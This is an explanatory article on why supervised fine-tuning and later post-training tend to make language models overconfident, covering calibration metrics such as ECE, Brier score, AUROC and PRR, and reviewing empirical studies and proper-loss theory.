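# Why fine-tuning can make language models overconfident, and what repeated training facts contribute

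## What does it mean for a language model to be overconfident?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what could come next. We can measure its confidence in an answer from those probabilities or by asking the model for a percentage. A model is overconfident on a set of questions when its average confidence is higher than its average accuracy, for example when its confidence averages 90% but only 70% of its answers are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users tend to act on wrong answers that sound sure and double-check right answers that sound hesitant, while automated systems use confidence to decide whether to act, ask or stop.

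Overconfidence often appears or grows after a model's first and largest stage of training. Explaining how this happens requires some terms, so we start with where the model's probabilities come from.

### From scores to probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1.

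p(token i) = exp(logit i) / sum over all tokens j of exp(logit j)

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the first token's probability to 0.87. Larger gaps between logits are therefore enough to make a model more confident, even when its preferred answer stays the same.

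To write text, the model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and computes a new distribution for the next position. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the next token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the loss

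Pretraining produces a base model by training a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Each prediction is usually scored with the cross-entropy loss, also called negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.61 when it is 0.01. It reaches zero only at a probability of 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss. The "correct" token is just the one that came next in the training text, so if the text contains a false statement, predicting that statement lowers the loss.

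A base model continues text, so when asked a question, it may ramble or produce more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning when the examples are instructions and responses, trains the base model further on prompts paired with good answers. The loss function stays the same as in pretraining, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. However, developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to predict answers and not users' questions. Many developers then add further stages, such as reinforcement learning on human preferences. A released "instruct" model has therefore often been through more than SFT, which complicates comparisons with its base model.

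Fine-tuning datasets are small compared with pretraining corpora, and developers often train on them for more than one epoch, or full pass through the data. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) used 5,000 examples and a single epoch to compare learning rates and batch sizes, so each answer entered the loss once. The fine-tuning runs in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lasted six epochs on small question-answering datasets, so each answer entered the loss six times.

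### Three ways to read confidence

Researchers mean at least three different things by a model's confidence.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is token probability. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen letter, usually rescaled so that the probabilities of the available letters sum to 1. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its token probabilities. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead.

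Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree in meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to reduce each response to a short standard answer, then take the share of responses that give the most common answer as the model's confidence.

Another measure is stated confidence, which is what the model writes about its own certainty when asked, as a percentage or in words like "probably". The model generates the percentage as a token, and *ConfTuner* (2025) reads the model's probabilities over the numbers 0 to 100 at the point where that token will appear. The stated percentage need not match the model's probability for the answer, or how often the model would repeat the answer.

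Different readings of confidence can give very different values for the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The top answer has a probability of 0.5, but the first two answers mean the same thing, so about 90% of repeated samples would agree on Paris. If the same model wrote 70% when asked for a percentage, its confidence in Paris would be 0.5, 0.9 or 0.7, depending on the reading.

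The readings can also give different results when the answer is wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of a researcher's PhD dissertation. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. The tone of each reply suggested certainty, even though the disagreement among the three suggested there was none.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 open models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probabilities the models gave the answer letters matched accuracy best, agreement over ten samples came second overall, and the percentages the models stated came last. The models tended to state round figures such as 25%, 50% and 75%. Their stated confidence sometimes fell below 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess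 would be right 25% of the time.

Even a single measure of confidence can change with the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected answers from five open models on four question sets, then varied the text before each answer while keeping the answer and its right-or-wrong label fixed. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence score. Token confidence was below accuracy (underconfident) in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, but above accuracy (overconfident) in all 20 after the original prompt. A claim that a model is overconfident should therefore specify the confidence measure and the prompt.

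### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives at 70% confidence, 70% are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Calibration is measured over many answers, so one wrong answer at 90% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated. A calibrated model should get one in ten of those wrong.

To check calibration, researchers group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, since accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

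The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the answers. Here is an invented model that has answered twenty questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
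| 0.90 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 10/20 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 6/20 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 4/20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.17. Average confidence is 0.69 and average accuracy is 12/20, or 0.60, so the model is overconfident by 0.09 on average. This gap is smaller than the ECE because the model is underconfident in the bottom group. That underconfidence partly cancels the overconfidence in the other groups when we compare averages, but it adds to the ECE. A high ECE shows that confidence doesn't match accuracy, but we need the averages or the diagram to tell whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

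ECE has known weaknesses. Its value depends on how the researcher draws the groups. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses ten groups of equal width, which is a common convention. Accuracy is also noisy in small groups. In the table, one more right answer at 0.30 would raise that group's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.75. A model can also have an ECE of 0 without being of much use. This would happen if the model gave all twenty answers a confidence of 0.60, since 60% of them are right.

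The Brier score is harder to satisfy this way. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. At 0.90 confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The Brier score and cross-entropy are both proper losses, meaning that their expected values are lowest when the stated probabilities equal the true ones.

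For the twenty answers above the Brier score is 0.261. As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, the score splits into parts for calibration, resolution and uncertainty, and the example shows what each does:

- Miscalibration adds 0.031, the weighted average of the squared gaps.
- Resolution subtracts 0.010. This is the credit for sorting answers into groups whose accuracy differs from the overall 60%.
- Uncertainty adds 0.240, which depends only on overall accuracy.

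Assigning a confidence of 0.60 to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.240. Keeping the original groups but setting each group's confidence to its actual accuracy (0.70, 0.50 and 0.50) would give 0.230. ECE is zero in both cases, so only the Brier score reflects the extra information in the grouped version.

Few developers publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include them. Outside researchers can fully measure token probabilities only in models that make them available, so much of the evidence comes from open models of modest size.

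### Why good ranking is not good calibration

Accuracy is how often a model's answers are right, and it doesn't determine whether the model is calibrated. A weak model that gets 30% of questions right with 30% confidence is calibrated, while a strong model that gets 90% right with 99% confidence is overconfident.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The twenty answers in the table have an AUROC of about 0.60.

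AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so any rescaling that keeps that order leaves it unchanged. This is why a confidence signal can be well calibrated but fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes. The model that always gives 0.60 and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes an opposite case, where AUROC is perfect although no confidence value exceeds 0.001. A user could rank those answers reliably but couldn't tell from the confidence values how many to trust.

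Training can therefore improve AUROC while worsening ECE. Suppose a model answers ten questions with 0.60 confidence each and gets six right. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. After further training, it gives the same ten answers, but with 0.95 confidence on the six right ones and 0.85 on the four wrong ones. AUROC rises to 1 because every right answer now ranks above every wrong one. But average confidence rises to 0.91 while accuracy stays at 0.60, and ECE rises to 0.37. This change helps a system that sends its least certain answers to a human for checking, but it harms a reader who relies on the stated 85% being accurate.

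Terranova and colleagues found this pattern in real models when they compared base models with their instruct versions. Instruction tuning generally improved discrimination and worsened calibration when they read confidence from letter probabilities or from agreement among samples. Calibration improved for stated confidence. They compared released models, so SFT may not be the only cause of either change.

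Kim and Kang's experiment also separates the two properties. When they placed the same answers after the prompt that had produced them instead of after the bare question, average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while average ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308. ECE shifted a lot for individual combinations of model and question set, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out in the average. The higher confidence usually brought scores closer to accuracy when accuracy was above 50%, but never when it was lower.

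### Memorisation and hallucination

A model memorises a training example when it reproduces that example because it was trained on it, without using a rule that extends to new cases. A model that has learned to add can handle sums it never saw in training, but no rule leads from a person's name to their birthday. A memorised statement can be true or false, depending on whether the training text was accurate.

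A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a model, such as the invented dissertation titles. OpenAI sometimes reserves the word for falsehoods delivered with confidence, but the broader sense is more useful here because it separates error from confidence. A calibrated model still hallucinates, because three in ten of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are wrong. A model can also hallucinate less but become more overconfident, for example if its accuracy rises by five percentage points and its confidence by twenty.

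## Does fine-tuning make models more overconfident?

Fine-tuning usually makes models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Post-training, which means all training after pretraining, tends to raise a model's confidence by more than its accuracy. The size of the effect varies a lot between models and datasets, and on some tasks fine-tuning makes confidence more informative. It is also hard to separate the effect of SFT from that of later training stages.

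### The first measurements

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI published two reliability diagrams for part of MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Confidence was the probability the model gave each answer letter. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained model was much less so. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tried, so post-training had not made GPT-4 worse at answering questions. The diagrams cover only the model before and after post-training, so they don't show which stage caused the change.

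Zhu and colleagues did the training themselves, so they could measure calibration during it. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open base model from Meta, for three epochs on each of two instruction datasets, cut to the same size. One was Alpaca, which an OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written tasks, and the other was OpenAssistant, which volunteers had written. The researchers tested the models on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia passages and on MMLU.

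In almost every run, more training meant worse calibration, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Training on Alpaca harmed calibration more than training on OpenAssistant. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch, but its ECE then rose quickly. So two researchers using the same data could reach opposite conclusions if one stopped after the first epoch and the other after the third.

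Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because it is less varied. When they mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed dense clusters and OpenAssistant's were more spread out. They call this explanation mostly intuition, and the comparison can't show whether it is right, because the datasets also differ in that Alpaca was written by a machine and OpenAssistant by people.

They also tried LoRA, a method that freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, extra epochs often raised ECE by only about 0.001. Calibration therefore depends on how much of the model can change during training, as well as on the training data.

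### Released models before and after post-training

Later studies compared many more models. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) drew reliability diagrams on MMLU for several open models with and without instruction tuning. The tuned versions were visibly overconfident, even though their developers had used different instruction datasets.

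A model's released version has had more training than its base version, and people normally use it through a chat format, which marks some of the text as the user's and some as the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effects of these two differences by testing six open models on MMLU in three conditions: the base model, the post-trained model with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained model with its chat format. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters.

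| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained with plain prompt | ECE, post-trained with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
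| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

All six models became more accurate and less calibrated. On average, post-training raised ECE by 0.131 and the chat format added another 0.027, so post-training accounts for more than four fifths of the total increase. The worst case is Gemma 3 4B, with an ECE of almost exactly 0.42. A model would get that score if it gave every answer 100% confidence and was right 58% of the time.

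Model size also seems to matter. In each of the three families, ECE rose at most about half as much in the larger model as in the smaller one. Three pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that results from small open models carry over in full to the largest ones.

Token probabilities can also be unreliable in ways other than overconfidence. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five developers on four multiple-choice datasets. Instruction tuning raised ECE in most model families. Many of the tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, which the researchers call polarisation. Mistral's models were an exception.

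ECE doesn't always reveal polarisation, because it can be 0 even when every answer has the same confidence. A model that gives every answer 95% confidence looks calibrated on a test where it gets 95% right, but badly overconfident on a harder one where it gets half right. Müller and colleagues therefore looked at both ECE and the spread of confidence values.

Müller and colleagues found that results for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their working, and their probabilities were as polarised as those of ordinary instruction-tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options in their working and were calibrated about as well as the base models, or better. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not published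 enough detail to check.

### Do models trust their own answers more?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question and one of its four options, placing the option either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. They then measured the model's confidence that the answer was right in three ways: the probability it assigned to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a choice from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high".

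The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, whether or not it was right. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for the phrases. It varied widely between models; for stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and 1.5 in Llama 3.1 70B. The same pattern appeared on maths problems, on questions about common misconceptions and on MMLU questions without answer options. It also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, where the difference ranged from 8 to 22 points.

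The researchers call this "ownership bias". Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would have had the opposite effect, making the models more confident in the user's answers. The researchers chose the answers, and three out of four were wrong, so many of the "own" answers were ones the model would not have picked. The experiment therefore measures the effect of labeling an answer as the model's own or the user's, which could be different for answers that a model actually produced.

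Ownership bias also accounts for only part of the overconfidence. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, and still 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence, but calibration got worse in the six models here. The average ECE of stated percentages was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models with their chat format. One possible reason is that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options, which heavily penalises a model that tends to give high confidence to any answer it is shown. Post-training may improve the calibration of stated confidence for the answers a model chooses but worsen it for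 the answers it would have rejected.

### A study with mixed results

The evidence so far comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, but developers often fine-tune models to write longer answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) studied three such tasks: translating English into Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage (the SQuAD dataset) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). The researchers fine-tuned six models, from the small BART Base to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and computed twelve confidence scores for each, giving 216 combinations of model, dataset and score.

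By the study's measure, calibration got worse after SFT in 112 combinations and better in 104. Of these changes, 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning changes calibration a lot, but that the direction can't be predicted from the original model.

What they call calibration is different from the calibration that ECE measures. A translation is rarely just right or wrong, so they gave each output a quality score and used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality. To compute it, we discard outputs one at a time, starting with the least confident, and track the average quality of those that remain. We then compare the result with random discarding and with a perfect ordering:

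PRR = (area for the confidence score − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

Suppose a model gives four answers with confidence 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the first and third are right. Accuracy starts at 0.50. As we discard the least confident answers one by one, accuracy changes to 0.667, then 0.50, then 1. These four values average 0.667, which we can use as the area. A perfect ordering would discard both wrong answers first and average 0.792, while a random one would average 0.50. PRR is therefore (0.667 − 0.50)/(0.792 − 0.50), or about 0.57. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance.

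Like AUROC, PRR depends only on the order of the confidences, so PRR and ECE can lead to different conclusions. If fine-tuning raised the four confidences to 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, PRR would stay at 0.57 while the model became far more overconfident. The 104 improvements therefore don't mean that overconfidence fell in 104 cases.

The even split is also open to doubt. Two of the twelve scores are average token probability, which is high when a model is sure, and average token entropy, which is high when a model is unsure. They carry much the same information, so once we reverse the sign of entropy, they should improve or worsen together. In the study's results, they move in opposite directions by similar amounts in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. For BART on SQuAD, PRR rose by 0.626 with token probability and fell by 0.638 with entropy.

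The most likely explanation is that the researchers did not reverse the sign of entropy and several similar scores. If so, about half the scores have the wrong sign, and a nearly even split would appear even if fine-tuning had a consistent effect. Average token probability doesn't have this problem. With that score alone, PRR rose in 13 of the 18 combinations and fell in five, four of them on maths problems. This fits Terranova and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning tends to improve discrimination.

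Another comparison in the study bears more directly on overconfidence. The researchers compared each output after one epoch with the output for the same input at the end of training, using average token probability as the confidence score. In most combinations, confidence and quality usually moved in the same direction. But in 13 of the 18 combinations, more outputs gained confidence and lost quality than did the opposite. The clearest case was Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, where 51% of outputs gained confidence and lost quality, and 12% did the opposite. The main exception was Flan-T5, a small model that was already instruction-tuned. In translation, 80% of its outputs lost confidence while improving in quality.

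In one of the study's examples, a model correctly answered before fine-tuning that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70.

The study also reports that scores based on agreement between samples drifted towards underconfidence. But the score it used was a variance, which rises when samples disagree, so the doubt about signs applies here too.

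Training length and dataset size both affected the results. PRR fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. Changing the number of training examples between 100 and 2,000 made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations, and in 13 when the number of training steps was fixed. The even split may be unreliable, but anyone who relies on confidence scores should still test them again after fine-tuning.

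Results are also mixed for models that handle images as well as text. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL on questions about pictures, before and after fine-tuning. Average confidence rose, but so did accuracy, and calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened.

### How much of the effect comes from SFT?

SFT can produce large calibration errors without any preference training or reinforcement learning. Besides comparing released models, Huang and colleagues ran SFT on three base models with three instruction datasets. They chose the best of four learning rates for each model and tested it with five worked examples in the prompt. The ECE on MMLU was:

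| Fine-tuning data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 | 0.113 | 0.343 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096 | 0.050 | 0.341 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.353 |

For Llama 3 8B, ECE was three times as high after fine-tuning on Alpaca as after OpenHermes, although accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. For Gemma 2 2B, ECE was about 0.35 whichever dataset was used. So neither the dataset nor the model alone is enough to predict ECE.

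The table also helps answer the question Zhu and colleagues left open. OpenHermes is machine-written, like Alpaca, but gave the lowest ECE in two of the three models, so machine-written data is not harmful in itself. Alpaca's lack of variety remains a plausible explanation, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

Evidence about the later stages of training is less clear. Zhu and colleagues followed SFT on Alpaca with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that a separate reward model scores highly. Three epochs of RLHF did not make calibration significantly worse. But they used LoRA for this stage, and LoRA had limited the harm from SFT, so it may have limited the harm from RLHF too. The model's calibration was also already poor before RLHF began.

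Other evidence points to preference training as a major cause. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model and found that the base and SFT-only versions were better calibrated than the one that also had preference training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research showing that reward models tend to give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are right, which would teach a model to sound sure.

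So we can't say how much of the overconfidence in released chat models comes from SFT. For example, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an average rise in ECE of 0.131 from post-training as a whole. To separate the effects of the stages, researchers would need to train the same model with and without each one. Müller and colleagues call for such experiments, which they could not run because developers do not disclose how they train their models.

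### Frontier models in 2026

Recent measurements of leading commercial models mostly use stated confidence, and the results vary widely. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the study's clean tasks and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

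*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stated less confidence than its accuracy justified on all four types of question. It also had the best Brier score of the models tested, at 0.103, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, at 0.367. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports similar overall calibration errors on logic proofs for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, between 0.12 and 0.13. But these three differed at the highest confidence level, where the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Most of the other models were badly overconfident at that level, which is where users are most likely to rely on an answer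 without checking it.

A model's confidence can be somewhat informative even on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It then tried the 87 that remained after an audit. Its predictions distinguished the problems it settled from the others with an AUROC of 0.714, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

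None of these studies can measure the effect of fine-tuning, because the companies have not released the base versions of these models. But they show that heavily post-trained models aren't always overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was underconfident after post-training, at least in the confidence it stated.

### When does the effect appear?

The evidence that fine-tuning tends to make models overconfident is strongest for one measure, the probability a model gives to the letter of its answer on a multiple-choice test. Calibration on this measure got worse for all six models in the main comparison and for most of the families that Müller and colleagues tested. For stated confidence, the studies disagree about the direction of the change. For agreement between samples, Terranova and colleagues found worse calibration after instruction tuning, while Müller and colleagues found that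 tuned models were still well calibrated on long scientific answers. For ranking, fine-tuning seems to help more often than it hurts.

Even for letter probabilities, the effect depends on how the model is fine-tuned. Models are most likely to become overconfident after several epochs of full fine-tuning on narrow data. After a single epoch on varied data, or with LoRA, calibration can stay about the same or improve. Smaller models seem to become more overconfident than larger ones, although the evidence for this is limited.

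"Tends to" therefore means that overconfidence is a common result of ordinary training choices. It doesn't mean that every fine-tuned model is overconfident, or that a model's confidence no longer helps tell its better answers from its worse ones.

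## Why are pretrained models often well calibrated, and what changes in fine-tuning?

Base models are often well calibrated because the cross-entropy loss goes up when confidence and accuracy differ. SFT uses the same loss, but minimising it leads to calibration only under certain conditions, which pretraining roughly meets and SFT often doesn't.

### Why a proper loss favours calibration

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and on the questions where it is 70% sure, it is right 60% of the time. Its loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.357 on each right answer and −ln 0.3 = 1.204 on each wrong one. The average is:

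0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 1.204 = 0.696

If the model gave the same answers with 60% confidence, the average loss would fall to 0.673, the lowest possible for those answers. At 50% the average loss is 0.693, and at 99% it is 1.848. The model can make this gain just by giving 60% wherever it used to give 70%, without learning anything new about the questions.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for replacing confidence values with others, such as "change 70% to 60%", lowers its expected loss. If 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right, a proper loss is already lowest at 70%, so changing that value can't help. If some other share is right, replacing 70% with that share lowers the loss.

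This property is a form of local loss optimality, which means that a particular kind of small change can't reduce the model's loss, although the model may be far from the best possible one. For example, a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day has this property, despite knowing nothing specific about tomorrow's weather.

We should expect training to remove large calibration errors more reliably than small ones, because correcting a large error reduces the loss more. For the squared loss used in the Brier score, Błasiok and colleagues prove that a simple correction could reduce the loss by at least the square of the calibration error (in a smoothed version). In the example, the error is 0.1, and the correction reduces the loss by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. Correcting an error of 0.01 would reduce it by only 0.0001.

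Besides a proper loss, calibration requires a model that can represent the needed correction. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. In their example, two classes are equally common, with the first spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the second between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 in the overlap and 1 above it. No S-shaped curve has those steps, so the curve with the lowest loss is badly miscalibrated. A deep network can represent many such corrections with a few extra layers, so a well-trained one is unlikely to miss them.

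### From single answers to whole sentences

A language model's confidence in an open-ended answer is also hard to adjust, because no single number represents it. To become less confident that the capital of France is Paris, a model has to lower the probability of "Paris", "It's Paris" and every other response with that meaning, and it has to start doing so at the first token.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the theorem to this case. They consider changes that multiply the probability of every response expressing the model's most probable answer by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. The factor depends only on the model's total confidence in that answer. For example, a factor of 0.643 lowers a confidence of 0.7 to 0.6, because 0.7 × 0.643 = 0.45 and 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no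 change of this kind would lower its cross-entropy loss on those questions.

The equivalence doesn't show that training produces such a model. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues rely on two further steps, which they support with proofs of weaker claims. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. They then argue that the correction is easy to learn when the model can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, which is easier than knowing what is true.

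Taken together, the theory expects calibration under four conditions:

- The training loss is proper.
- Training has found the easy improvements in the loss on new questions, and not just on the training examples.
- The test questions come from the same distribution as the training data.
- The model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing.

No model meets the third condition exactly, since nobody pretrains a model only on trivia questions. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that pretraining data is so large and varied that models behave as if they had trained on the test sets. They would not expect this to hold for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where much of the pretraining text supports the wrong answer.

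### How well the predictions hold up

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, all with open-ended answers. They measured confidence as the agreement among 50 sampled responses to each question. They asked for answers as a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its working first.

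Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. The more accurate models were no better calibrated than the others. So calibration doesn't seem to require much knowledge, which is what the theory predicts. Instruct models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

Chain-of-thought also harmed calibration on maths problems, even in base models. According to the theory, this is because a model can't predict its final answer until it has done the working. The base models were underconfident because the most common answer was almost always right on the easier problems but often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples.

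The researchers also tested the fourth condition more directly. They used LoRA to train five Qwen2.5 base models, each to predict the distribution of its own answers to school maths problems. Where the predictions were good, the original model tended to be well calibrated. Most of the poor predictions came from chain-of-thought, so this result partly repeats the previous one. But the smallest model also predicted its full-sentence answers poorly, and the original version was poorly calibrated on them, as the theory implies.

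### The case against blaming SFT

The theory also covers SFT, because its loss is proper. This fits a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, in which Nakkiran and colleagues found that the SFT-only version stayed closer to calibrated than the version trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) after SFT.

DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes the recipe behind these two fine-tuned models, in which GPT-4 rated the responses. The DPO loss depends on how far training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, not on whether the resulting probability matches how often the response is right, so there is no theoretical reason to expect calibration.

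Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 60% of a group of questions that the model can't tell apart. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. But if the reward is one point for each right answer, answering "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise, at random, averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question, while always answering "yes" averages 0.60. The reward is therefore highest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 1, even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

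Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared the three kinds of training on the same data. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already had reinforcement learning, and trained it further with SFT, with DPO or with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. On classification and multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence by the probability of the chosen label. On maths and trivia questions, they used the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. The averages over seven tasks were:

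| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

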